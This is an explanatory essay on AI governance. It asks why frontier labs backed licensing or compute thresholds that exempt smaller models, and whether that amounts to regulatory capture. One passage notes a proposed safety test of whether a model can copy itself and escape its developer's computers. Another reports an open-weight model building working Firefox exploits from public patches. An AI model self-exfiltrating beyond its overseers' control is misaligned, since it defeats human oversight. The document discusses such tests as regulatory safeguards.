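# Why frontier AI labs backed rules that exempt smaller models, and the charge of regulatory capture

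## What the labs proposed in 2023 and what they left out

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of ChatGPT maker OpenAI, told the US Senate that developers of the most powerful artificial intelligence systems should need a licence. Six days later OpenAI called for an international body to inspect such systems. Both times OpenAI also asked governments to exempt less capable models. Other leading AI companies, known as labs, came to favour rules with a similar limit.

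People have argued ever since about why the labs backed an exemption for smaller models. The labs say it spares small developers and puts the burden on the few companies able to carry it. Some critics think the rules would protect the labs from competitors. Others think the labs wanted to avoid strict regulation, and that asking for rules on future systems helped them do so for the products they were already selling.

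A threshold is a line above which a rule applies, and legislators can base it on computing power, capability, spending or revenue. The unit of computing power ("compute") is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. The total number of FLOPs used in training measures a model's scale. A common estimate is six FLOPs per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of one) of training text, so training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOPs. A compute threshold applies to models trained with more than a set number of FLOPs, and later laws have used 10^25 and 10^26. A capability threshold depends on what a model can do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

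Under licensing, a developer needs a regulator's permission to build or release a model, and the regulator can withdraw that permission. Registration is milder because the developer must notify the regulator but doesn't need its approval. A frontier model is, roughly, a general-purpose model at or near the best existing capability, though definitions differ. Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the regulated industry, or its leading firms, instead of the public.

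### The superintelligence post

The exemption is easiest to see in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, a short post published on 22 May 2023 by Altman and two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They used "superintelligence" to mean systems far more capable than even artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most of what people can. They thought AI could conceivably exceed experts in most fields within ten years and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations.

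OpenAI's 2023 post "Governance of superintelligence" called for the leading developers to coordinate, either through a joint project set up by major governments or by agreeing to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year. It also called for an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world, and for research on how to make a superintelligence safe, which it described as an open question.

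OpenAI proposed that an international authority oversee any AI effort above a certain level of capability or of resources such as compute. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. OpenAI thought that tracking compute and energy use gave some hope that this could work. Companies could start by voluntarily adopting parts of the regime, and individual countries could impose it later. The authority would deal only with existential risk and leave other matters, such as what an AI may say, to each country.

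Under the heading "What's not in scope", the three founders then wrote that companies and open-source projects should be free to develop models below a "significant capability threshold" without this kind of regulation, including burdens such as licences and audits. (Open-source AI projects usually publish a model's trained parameters for anyone to download and run, so "open-weight" is the more exact term.) They gave two reasons. The risks of existing systems seemed to them comparable to those of other internet technologies, and applying similar standards to much weaker technology would weaken the focus on the systems that really worried them. OpenAI did not say how high the threshold should be, and almost every practical question about who would be subject to the rules depends on it.

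### Altman before the Senate

Altman had already made much of this case to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 16 May, where the senators' questions forced him to be more concrete. His written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a "crucial threshold of capabilities", along with incentives to comply. His spoken opening statement, as recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), refers instead to "licensing and testing requirements". By omitting registration, the spoken version no longer left room for a scheme in which developers would not need permission.

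Senator Lindsey Graham wanted an agency that could issue and revoke licences, so that a careless company could lose its business. Altman agreed that an agency should clearly have that power. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified alongside him, did not think the country needed a new agency and argued for rules on particular high-risk uses of AI. Big technology companies therefore did not all want licensing by capability in 2023.

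Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three rules they would make as king or queen for a day, and got the fullest version of Altman's plan:

- a new regulator, whose licence every project "above a certain scale of capabilities" would need and could lose;
- safety standards, with specific tests that a model must pass before deployment, for instance on whether it can copy itself and escape from its developer's computers;
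- audits by independent experts, who check whether the model meets those standards.

Kennedy later asked in writing for a specific list of the tests a model has to pass. In *Questions for the Record*, dated 22 June, Altman (2023) described how OpenAI made such decisions internally. Sometimes the company set a numerical target, such as a rate of refusals in some category of risk, and sometimes it made a broader judgement that its understanding of the risks had settled. A safety board gave extra review to models likely to be significantly more capable than earlier ones, often because they used much more compute in training. Models comparable to those already in use did not go to the board. This process looks a lot like the public proposal, with heavy scrutiny for models that go beyond the last generation and lighter scrutiny for the rest.

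Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman where the line should go. Altman first said that smaller companies, open-source developers and researchers working at a smaller scale should fall below it, though some rules might still apply to them. He told Senator Peter Welch much the same. He said the easiest line would be an amount of compute, though the figure would have to change over time. He preferred capability thresholds, which he thought harder to write but more accurate. When Ossoff asked which capabilities, Altman first tried to defer the answer to a later letter, then gave two examples: a model that can change people's behaviour or beliefs by persuading or manipulating them, and a model that could help create novel biological agents.

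The persuasion example is awkward because a persuasion threshold, taken literally, might have caught models that were already on sale. Earlier in the hearing, Altman had told Senator Josh Hawley that these models' ability to manipulate and persuade was one of his greatest concerns, with an election coming the next year. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and the third witness, had cited a paper, not yet peer reviewed, in which opinionated language models changed their users' views.

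Altman did not intend that. He had told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today" but for the approach to AGI, which he said might take a long time. The two answers are hard to reconcile, though he told Ossoff he was speaking off the cuff. In a later letter answering written questions from Senators Kennedy, Tillis, Durbin and Blumenthal, he left open exactly how to define the models in question and how to avoid unduly burdening smaller firms.

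### GPT-4 was exempt too

The exemption sounds like a favour to start-ups and hobbyists. It also covered everything OpenAI sold at the time, including GPT-4, its best model.

The clearest evidence is OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023), sent on 12 June to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency that had asked how to hold AI developers accountable. OpenAI supported licences for creating models "likely to prove more capable than models previously shown to be safe". Altman used nearly the same words to the senators ten days later. GPT-4 had come out in March after more than six months of evaluation, and Altman had testified that the benefits of OpenAI's tools vastly outweighed their risks. By the company's own standards, GPT-4 was therefore among the models already shown to be safe, with which an agency would compare later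 ones.

A licence requirement would not have affected OpenAI's next big model right away, either. Altman told Hawley that the company was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months.

OpenAI also did not say who would decide whether a model had been "previously shown to be safe". If a developer's own tests were enough, each successful release would raise the threshold for the next model, giving the developer a large say in where it was set. If an agency had to agree, someone would still have to examine GPT-4.

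OpenAI accepted that existing law applied to its current products, and it supported voluntary commitments on testing before release. At the hearing, Altman also backed independent audits and labels on AI-generated images. In its June comment, OpenAI called the scale of its computing a promising basis for extra duties on "actors like us". It also suggested that licensing rules for companies that provide computing power could help with enforcement. But each of these measures alone is less burdensome than a licence that an agency can revoke.

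Other thresholds were available, and some would have covered current products. Marcus, who also warned the senators about regulatory capture, proposed a safety review like the Food and Drug Administration's for medicines before anyone introduces a system to 100 million people. That threshold would cover popular products, however ordinary their technology, but not unreleased research models. OpenAI's threshold would have applied to a powerful new model before any customer saw it, but never to an old model, however many people used it. A company that sincerely feared future systems would choose OpenAI's threshold, but so would one that preferred not to ask permission for what it was already selling, so the wording of the proposals does not reveal a lab's motive.

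### What counts as frontier

In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and shared practices. Their joint announcement, published by Google as *Frontier Model Forum*, defined frontier models as large models that can do many kinds of task and whose abilities go beyond those "currently present in the most advanced existing models".

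Read literally, this definition covers only future models, because the best model on the market cannot exceed itself. That is strange, since the companies opened membership to organisations that develop *and deploy* frontier models. The definition makes more sense as a loose description of each new generation when it arrives. Under either reading, it is aimed at whatever comes after the current best, as OpenAI's licensing proposal was.

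The Frontier Model Forum now uses a broader definition, under which a frontier model is a general-purpose model that outperforms all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months, on either ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities. The Forum widened the definition to include more organisations that could contribute to its work. Both versions are membership criteria for an industry group, not draft laws, but they show how a definition works when it compares models with one another.

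Suppose model A is the best in the world when it comes out in January 2025, and a rival releases a better model, B, in July. Under the 2023 wording, A stops being a frontier model by July 2025 at the latest. Under the present wording, A keeps that status until July 2026, when B has been out for a year, and then loses it even though A itself hasn't changed. If a newcomer builds a model equal to A in August 2026, that model never counts as a frontier model.

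With a fixed compute threshold, by contrast, a model that starts above the line stays above it. If the threshold is 10^25 FLOPs and A took 2 × 10^25 to train, A remains covered, and so does the newcomer's model if it is trained the same way. As computing gets cheaper, more developers can afford a run of that size, so a rule that at first covered a few very large companies starts to cover mid-sized ones. Better algorithms have the opposite effect. The newcomer might match A with only 5 × 10^24 FLOPs and fall below the threshold, which is why Altman told Ossoff that the figure might have to come down.

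A relative definition exempts any developer that stays far enough behind the leaders, however capable its models become, while a fixed threshold exempts it only until its models cross that threshold. A capability threshold is also fixed, but it is based directly on the danger, so it covers a model that can help make a biological weapon even if many other models are more capable.

Anthropic often used the word "frontier" in 2023 without defining it precisely. *Frontier Model Security* (2023), its July post on protecting models from theft, gives neither a definition nor a numerical threshold. Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023), submitted in June to the same agency as OpenAI's comment, makes recommendations for "highly capable and general-purpose" models. Anthropic wanted developers to register large training runs with their home governments before starting them, but its list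 of recommendations gives no figure for "large".

Anthropic wanted a risk threshold, whereas OpenAI compared new models with old ones. Researchers still had to work out the threshold, and governments could then require evaluations of all models against it. For models below the threshold, existing safety standards would probably be enough, and the developer could deploy once someone had verified compliance. If a model was above the threshold and its safety measures fell short, deployment would stop and regulators would step in. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), a set of commitments the company made that September about its own models, gives some idea of the scale of harm it had in mind. The policy focused on catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it.

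The two labs' proposals would affect small developers differently. OpenAI wanted no licences or audits for models below its threshold. Anthropic's plan would require an evaluation of even a modest model, if only to determine whether it was above or below the threshold.

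## The labs' case for sparing smaller models

The labs defend the exemption on three grounds. They expect the most serious dangers to appear first in the most capable systems. They say a large lab can bear compliance costs that a start-up can't. And they think strict rules for ordinary models would distract regulators from the dangerous ones. All three arguments were reasonable in 2023, but the first has weakened since then, as freely available models have come close to the leading models in capability.

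### Danger appears first at the frontier

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, made the fullest version of this argument two months after the Senate hearing. Seven of the 24 authors listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft as an affiliation, and most of the others worked at universities and think tanks. (Authorship didn't commit anyone to every claim.)

They started by observing that a model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly with more compute and data, while a particular skill can appear suddenly. Language models had abruptly become able to unscramble words, for instance. Some researchers think this suddenness is an illusion, because a test that gives no credit for nearly right answers makes steady progress look sudden. Anderljung and colleagues replied that a nearly right answer is often worthless, and that what matters with a self-driving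 car, for example, is how often it crashes.

If they are right, the developer of the most powerful model yet can't know in advance what it will be able to do, and can't test for everything afterwards. A weaker model is less likely to have unexpected abilities. If a thorough evaluation finds that one model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, a model that is worse at everything probably can't either, so a regulator would learn little by testing it. But the authors cautioned that an apparently weaker model may have better data or a newer algorithm, and so be stronger in the area that matters.

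They also had a reason to act early. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to build but far less to run, so many more people could misuse one than could build one. Capabilities also spread fast. Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers in February 2023, and within a week users had posted it on public websites. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had a model that outperformed it. Once criminals or hostile governments have a dangerous capability, no regulator can take it back, so the checks have to come before the first model with that capability leaves the lab.

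### Start-ups can't carry the same costs

Altman made this argument near the end of the May 2023 hearing, when Senator Peter Welch, who wanted a new agency, asked what could go wrong with one. According to the official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Altman named two risks. The agency might slow American industry so much that China or someone else made faster progress. It might also impose a burden that "a company like us could handle but a smaller one couldn't".

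He wanted the pressure to fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, without slowing down start-ups or open-source projects. He added in passing that these smaller developers would still have to "comply with things", because people can cause great harm with a smaller model. That risk is the main difficulty for the labs' case.

Anderljung and colleagues estimated that a training run of 10^26 FLOPs would cost close to $100 million, or more, in computing alone. A developer with that much to spend can presumably afford an audit. If testing and paperwork cost $2 million per model, they would add 2% to the cost of a $100 million training run but triple the cost of a $1 million one.

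They also thought the exemption had to be clear. A university group that needs a lawyer to find out whether a rule applies has already paid part of its cost. Strict rules for the largest models may also help the small companies that build on those models. A start-up that makes a medical chatbot from a larger company's model could rely partly on tests that company had to do.

### Regulators have limited attention

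OpenAI spent only a sentence on this argument in its superintelligence post. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, gave a better reason for it when he warned that the companies would "run circles around" a new agency that lacked money and scientific expertise. An agency with 50 good evaluators could examine ten models closely, but not the thousands that people publish online, most of which are harmless.

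Altman made a related point to Senator Cory Booker, who was worried about corporate concentration. In Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), Altman says that having few leading developers brings both benefits and dangers, and that one benefit is that there are fewer to watch carefully. GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* also quotes him asking for "incredible scrutiny on us and our competitors". Wanting to watch a few companies closely can easily lead to preferring that there be only a few, though Altman did say that consumers needed a choice.

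The argument doesn't justify leaving ordinary AI alone. Anderljung and colleagues also wanted governments to deal urgently with the risks of existing systems, through other rules. When Welch asked IBM's Christina Montgomery his question about perils, she named the risk of not holding companies accountable for harms they were already causing.

### How the exemption became numbers

Anderljung and colleagues suggested a blanket exemption below, for example, 10^26 FLOPs as a starting point. Legislators have since written several versions of this exemption into law or draft law. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the European Commission's *Article 51* gives the current wording of its threshold. California's legislature passed SB 1047 the same year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* reproduces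 the bill, which combines a compute threshold with a cost threshold. The Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the milder law that California enacted a year later.

Anthropic has published two sets of thresholds. In *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), the company gave example thresholds and invited start-ups to comment on them. In its Advanced AI Framework (2026), it firmly recommended a second set to governments.

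| Rule | Threshold | Who falls below it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | More than 10^25 FLOPs creates a presumption of "systemic risk"; the Commission can also designate a model for its capabilities or impact | Developers of smaller models escape the extra safety duties, but still owe documentation from about 10^23 FLOPs |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing; for fine-tuning a covered model, at least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million | Anyone whose model misses either number, whatever the company's revenue |
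| SB 53 (in force) | More than 10^26 operations; the heaviest duties also require annual revenue above $500 million | Below 10^26, everyone; above it but under $500 million, a developer still owes a transparency report |
| Anthropic's 2025 proposal | Revenue of about $100 million a year, or research or capital spending of about $1 billion, as examples; compute and performance figures left open | Smaller developers, with the exact limits undecided |
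| Anthropic's 2026 framework | More than 10^25 FLOPs, and either more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion a year in AI research and development | Anyone below the compute threshold, and anyone below both money thresholds |

Training a model on 10 trillion tokens of text takes 10^25 FLOPs if the model has about 170 billion parameters, and 10^26 if it has about 1.7 trillion. Hobbyists and most university groups use far less compute than either amount.

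The harder cases are well-funded companies that are not yet giants. For example, a developer with $400 million in revenue and a $900 million research budget might spend $300 million training a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOPs. EU law would presume that this model poses a systemic risk, and SB 1047 would have covered it in full. Under SB 53, the developer would have to publish a transparency report, because, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains, that duty applies to all frontier developers, not only large ones. Under Anthropic's 2026 framework, the developer would have no obligations, even if the model were as dangerous as Anthropic's own.

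The European exemption is the least complete, because some duties still apply to models below the systemic-risk threshold. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* describes documentation and transparency duties that begin at a hundredth of that threshold.

### Amodei's claim to favour smaller rivals

In August 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further than Altman. He told the investor Gavin Baker in a reply on X that Anthropic wanted rules that would actively help its smaller competitors. Kahn reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defends his approach to regulation* (2026) that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, had just repeated his accusation that Amodei was pursuing regulatory capture.

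Amodei called the choice between regulation that concentrates power and technology that spreads it a false one. Fair institutions can spread power too, he wrote, as courts protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does. Anthropic therefore tried "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies "while *advantaging* smaller competitors". He gave several examples:

- SB 53 and SB 1047, which he said "completely exempt" companies below a certain revenue or training cost;
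- government testing that is more rigorous for frontier models than for those behind them;
- a proposal, in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", to control the pace of the very best models without constraining the developers who are catching up.

Under SB 53, a company with less than $500 million in revenue still has duties if it trains a frontier model, so "completely exempt" is too strong. The phrase is closer to the truth for SB 1047, though that bill's threshold was the cost of training a model, not revenue.

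The examples also differ greatly in how much they would help a rival. Kahn's newsletter put Anthropic on course for $65 billion in annual revenue. Publishing a safety document costs such a company almost nothing, so its competitors gain little when a law exempts them. Slowing down the best models would be a real sacrifice, because others could catch up. Amodei's claim is therefore strongest for the pacing proposal, which was not yet law.

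He supported the Trump administration's reported plan to test open-weight models as they get closer to the frontier, and didn't propose exempting them permanently. He wanted rules that allow these models while addressing their specific risks. In his view, open weights only partly solve the problem of concentrated power, because they shift power towards whoever has the most computing hardware.

### Smaller models catch up

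Some small systems were already dangerous in 2023. Anderljung and colleagues described an experiment in which researchers used a narrow drug-discovery system to search for the most toxic molecules it could find, and it identified more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. The authors left such systems to other laws, because people who build a narrow dangerous tool generally know what they are building. A cheap general-purpose model is a harder problem for the exemption, because its developer may not know it is dangerous.

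If better algorithms halve the compute needed for any given skill every year, a dangerous skill that first appears at 10^26 FLOPs will need only 10^25 about three years and four months later. After that, a model could have the skill and still be exempt under a fixed threshold of 10^25. Anderljung and colleagues accepted that, under a fixed threshold, exempt models become more likely to be dangerous over time.

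Open-weight models are the most pressing case because nobody can withdraw them once they are released. The research group Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its own capability index.

Other estimates are longer. An earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* put the usual lag at 6 to 18 months. The four-month figure may therefore understate the gap, though even ten months is short.

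Open-weight models aren't necessarily small. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Tunguz, an investor who tracks the gap. That figure doesn't reveal how much compute the training took, because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, but Kimi K3 is not a hobbyist project. The gap is mainly an argument against exempting models for being behind the leaders, as OpenAI's 2023 wording did. It also counts against revenue thresholds, since a company that gives its models away may earn little from very capable ones.

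Some models in this group already have dangerous skills. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, was given Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

The labs can still reasonably reply that testing at the frontier gives everyone else months of warning in which to prepare before cheaper models catch up. On this view, smaller models needn't be harmless as long as society has had time to fix its software and build its defences. Half of Anthropic's 2026 framework deals with such defences, "wherever the capability originates". But the framework also says that the most important ones, such as disease surveillance and stockpiles, take years to build. A warning of four to ten months is useful for patching a browser but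 much too short to prepare for a pandemic.

### What moving the threshold leaves unsolved

A threshold can change over time. Anderljung and colleagues suggested a formula that would lower it automatically as models improved on standard tests. Anthropic's framework calls for a review at least once a year. The EU law requires the Commission to amend its threshold when technology makes this necessary.

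In practice, governments have been slow to update thresholds, and political pressure can favor raising them. In July 2025, France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). By April 2026, tens of models were about to cross the existing threshold and the Commission had still not committed to changing it, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The threshold was still 10^25 in the version of the law dated 27 July 2026.

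France and Germany had a point, since a fixed threshold covers more unremarkable models as computing gets cheaper. But raising the threshold would exempt more models that are both efficient and dangerous.

SB 1047 had another flaw. Inside Global Tech notes that from 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute threshold but not the $100 million training-cost threshold, which would only have risen with inflation. The bill covered only models that exceeded both, so a dangerous model that cost $50 million to train would have stayed exempt however low the agency set the compute threshold.

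A capability threshold avoids these problems in principle, and European law already goes some way towards one. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOPs, and the developer of a model above that threshold can contest the classification by showing what the model can and can't do, according to Technology's Legal Edge. But the EU Artificial Intelligence Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which doesn't measure how dangerous a model is.

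A capability threshold also requires someone to decide which capabilities count and how to measure them. Anthropic's framework says only that such a threshold may make sense over time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised OpenAI's 2026 framework for defining thresholds and measurement methods in much less detail than other parts of the plan.

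The deeper problem, as with Anthropic's 2023 plan, is that someone has to test even a modest model to find out which side of the threshold it is on. If every small developer must pay for the tests, the exemption no longer spares them the cost that Altman described to Welch. A lower compute threshold could limit testing to models that are plausibly dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues suggested something similar for open releases, with minimal requirements for models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the compute set by the main threshold, partly because another developer could download such a model and train it further. Alternatively, the government could pay for the tests. It could test an open-weight model without the developer's help, but if it waited until the release, it would be too late to stop the model from spreading.

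## The charge that thresholds keep competitors out

As computing gets cheaper, a fixed compute threshold covers more companies. Some critics think rules written for the largest companies end up protecting them this way. The leading labs can easily pay for audits and lawyers, while companies trying to catch up may struggle to. In that case, small developers would lose their exemption just as they become serious competitors.

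### Why a company might want regulation

The classic explanation of regulatory capture is the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which argues that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it operates mainly for their benefit. A few firms each have a lot to gain from a favourable rule, so they pay for lobbying and campaign contributions, while most of the millions of customers each lose too little to have a good reason to spend time finding out.

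Stigler listed the favours an industry might want from the state: subsidies, help with fixing prices, and limits on substitute products and on new competitors. Butter producers, for instance, wanted to suppress margarine. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airlines' routes and fares, had not let in any new major airline since its creation in 1938.

Stigler also noticed that small firms benefit from politics out of proportion to their market share. Under the original US quotas on imported oil, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of the oil they used each day, and the percentage fell as refineries got bigger. An exemption for small AI developers therefore fits his theory quite well, whether or not the leading labs want one.

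Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) how a firm can profit from a rule that costs it money. Suppose a rule adds $1 per unit to the leading firm's costs and $4 to its rivals' costs. If the rivals respond by raising their prices or selling less, and the market price rises by $3, the leader makes $2 more on each unit. It can gain this way without a long price war and without bankrupting its rivals. One of Salop and Scheffman's examples was a compulsory product standard that costs the dominant firm almost nothing.

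The general condition is short. Let *a* be the strictness of the rule, *P* the price at which the leader can sell a given output, and *AC* its average cost. A slightly stricter rule raises the leader's profit if

∂P/∂a > ∂AC/∂a

The leader gains from a rule only if the rule raises the price by more than it raises the leader's own average cost. The price rises only because rivals' costs rise, so if every rival is exempt, the price stays the same and the leader bears the added cost.

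A rule with an exemption protects the labs only if their rivals grow large enough to be covered and its costs then burden those rivals more than the labs. Both conditions can hold without bad faith, because a company can sincerely fear its own technology and still profit from the rules it asks for.

### The charge in 2023

Gary Marcus raised the danger of regulatory capture at the Senate hearing, right after Altman warned about burdens that small companies couldn't handle. According to Hendrix's transcript, Marcus feared a kind of greenwashing in which nothing really changes and "we just keep out the little players", because only big companies can bear the burden. He wasn't accusing Altman, with whom he said he fully agreed, and he still wanted an agency to review AI systems before release. Senator Blumenthal soon added that rules can help "the big guys" get bigger.

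There was already some reason to think that the large AI companies were worried. Twelve days earlier, the research firm SemiAnalysis had published a leaked memo by a Google engineer, titled *We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI*. A moat is a lasting barrier that keeps competitors out of a market. The engineer argued that open-source developers had been overtaking Google and OpenAI while the two companies watched each other. These developers, the engineer wrote, were doing things with about $100 and a model of 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion parameters.

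On this account the labs' most serious competition came from open-source models, and a licensing agency might dig the moat that the labs lacked.

But the memo is weak evidence about anyone's motives. It was the opinion of one engineer, who wanted Google to work with open-source developers and publish more of its own models, and who did not propose lobbying for licences.

The accusations became more direct that October. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team and had taught Altman at Stanford, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source. He said they were creating fear of human extinction, which lobbyists used to argue for laws that would badly damage open-source developers. He was especially harsh about licensing. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on X that Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis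 of Google DeepMind were attempting regulatory capture. He predicted that if they succeeded, a small number of companies would control AI.

Both men, like the labs, had money at stake. Meta was giving away its LLaMA models, and Ng ran a fund that builds AI start-ups. That doesn't make them wrong. Altman answered on X in November that he supported regulation of frontier systems and opposed regulatory capture.

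The figures support Altman, at least for 2023. The largest LLaMA model had 65 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. That works out at about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOPs, roughly a twentieth of 10^25. The model was also clearly weaker than GPT-4, so OpenAI's proposal would not have required a licence for it or for the cheap adaptations that alarmed the Google engineer.

But open models grew quickly. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs to train the largest open-weight model it released that July. A fixed threshold of 10^25 would have covered that model, which came out only fourteen months after the hearing. Meta could afford any plausible compliance cost, but its model was the kind of free competitor that Ng and LeCun wanted to protect.

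OpenAI's wording compared new models with old ones, so a developer would have needed a licence only when it tried to overtake the leaders. Requiring a licence at that point could hinder competition, although the leader would also have needed one for each new model, usually before anyone else.

Licensing would also shut out open-weight models, however rich their developers were, if it required developers to be able to withdraw a model from use. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off if an agency revokes the licence, but nobody can recall a model from thousands of other people's computers. This version of Ng's complaint is stronger than the one about paperwork.

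### Sacks against Anthropic

By 2025 the main target was Anthropic. That October David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied on X to a post by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Sacks accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and held it mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

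Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder, and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. A week later Amodei responded in a statement, which Nolan (2025) covered in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, along with a defence of the company by Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. Amodei pointed to the exemption in California's SB 53 for companies with less than $500 million in revenue. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense.

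The point about customers answers only part of the charge. Most start-ups buy access to models and build products on them, and Anthropic wants those companies to do well. But the few that train their own large models compete with Anthropic, and they are the ones regulatory capture would target.

SB 53 is poorly suited to keeping competitors out because it mostly requires smaller frontier developers to publish documents. Sacks has a stronger case when he objects to many states regulating at once. Even if each law were cheap to comply with, fifty laws with different definitions could take up a small legal team's time for a long while.

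Some people who want strict regulation share part of his suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thought Trump was foolish to say AI needed no regulation, but didn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Is 10^25 still the frontier?

The argument became more specific in October 2026, after the leak of a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the draft has a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOPs and a revenue test of $500 million. *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson confirming that the bill represents the proposals in the company's June framework.

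Sacks responded with a post headed "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?", whose opening appears in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, but that the bill as written would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, the day Amodei published a letter urging Congress to act (Terry, 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*). He said the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOPs was about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOPs of leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. He argued that smaller firms would feel the cost more than well-funded labs.

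He is right about the compute threshold. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, was trained with about 2 × 10^25 FLOPs, which is above Anthropic's threshold. Not every model above that threshold is a frontier model today.

"Most of Silicon Valley" is much harder to defend, because Anthropic's framework covers a developer above 10^25 only if it also meets a revenue or research-spending test. The $500 million revenue figure rises with inflation, so rising prices alone wouldn't push a company over it. In *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*, published by the Chinese business outlet Huxiu, 陈 (2026) counted five companies that would qualify today: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. That is probably too few, since Amazon and Microsoft also train large models and spend heavily on AI, but it is far from most of Silicon Valley. 陈 nonetheless described the rules as an expensive entry ticket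 for latecomers.

Sacks's claim depends heavily on the word "eventually", and two gaps in Anthropic's framework give the claim some support. Anthropic didn't define "AI-derived" revenue. If almost all software comes to include AI, a large software company could pass $500 million without selling anything that resembles a frontier model. Anthropic also didn't specify whether a company that downloads a large open-weight model and trains it a little further must count the original developer's compute. If it must, the company could cross the 10^25 threshold with very little training of its own. It would still have to meet the revenue or research budget threshold, so the rules would most likely catch successful mid-sized companies and would not affect two-person start-ups.

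### What a fixed cost does to a small developer

Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. In an hour it performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations, so a training run of 10^25 FLOPs takes about 6.9 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million. Suppose also that compliance costs every covered developer $5 million, whatever its size.

| Training compute | Cost of computing | Added by a $5 million compliance cost |
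|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOPs | $14 million | 36% |
| 10^26 FLOPs | $139 million | 3.6% |
| 10^27 FLOPs | $1.4 billion | 0.4% |

With a compute threshold alone, Sacks has a strong case. The smallest covered developer bears a burden 100 times heavier, relative to its computing costs, than the leader does. (Salaries and failed experiments would lower all the percentages, but the smaller company would still be worse off.)

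The relative burden also grows over time. If the price of computing halves every two years, a training run of 10^25 FLOPs will cost about $3.5 million after four years, and the same $5 million will add 144% to that cost.

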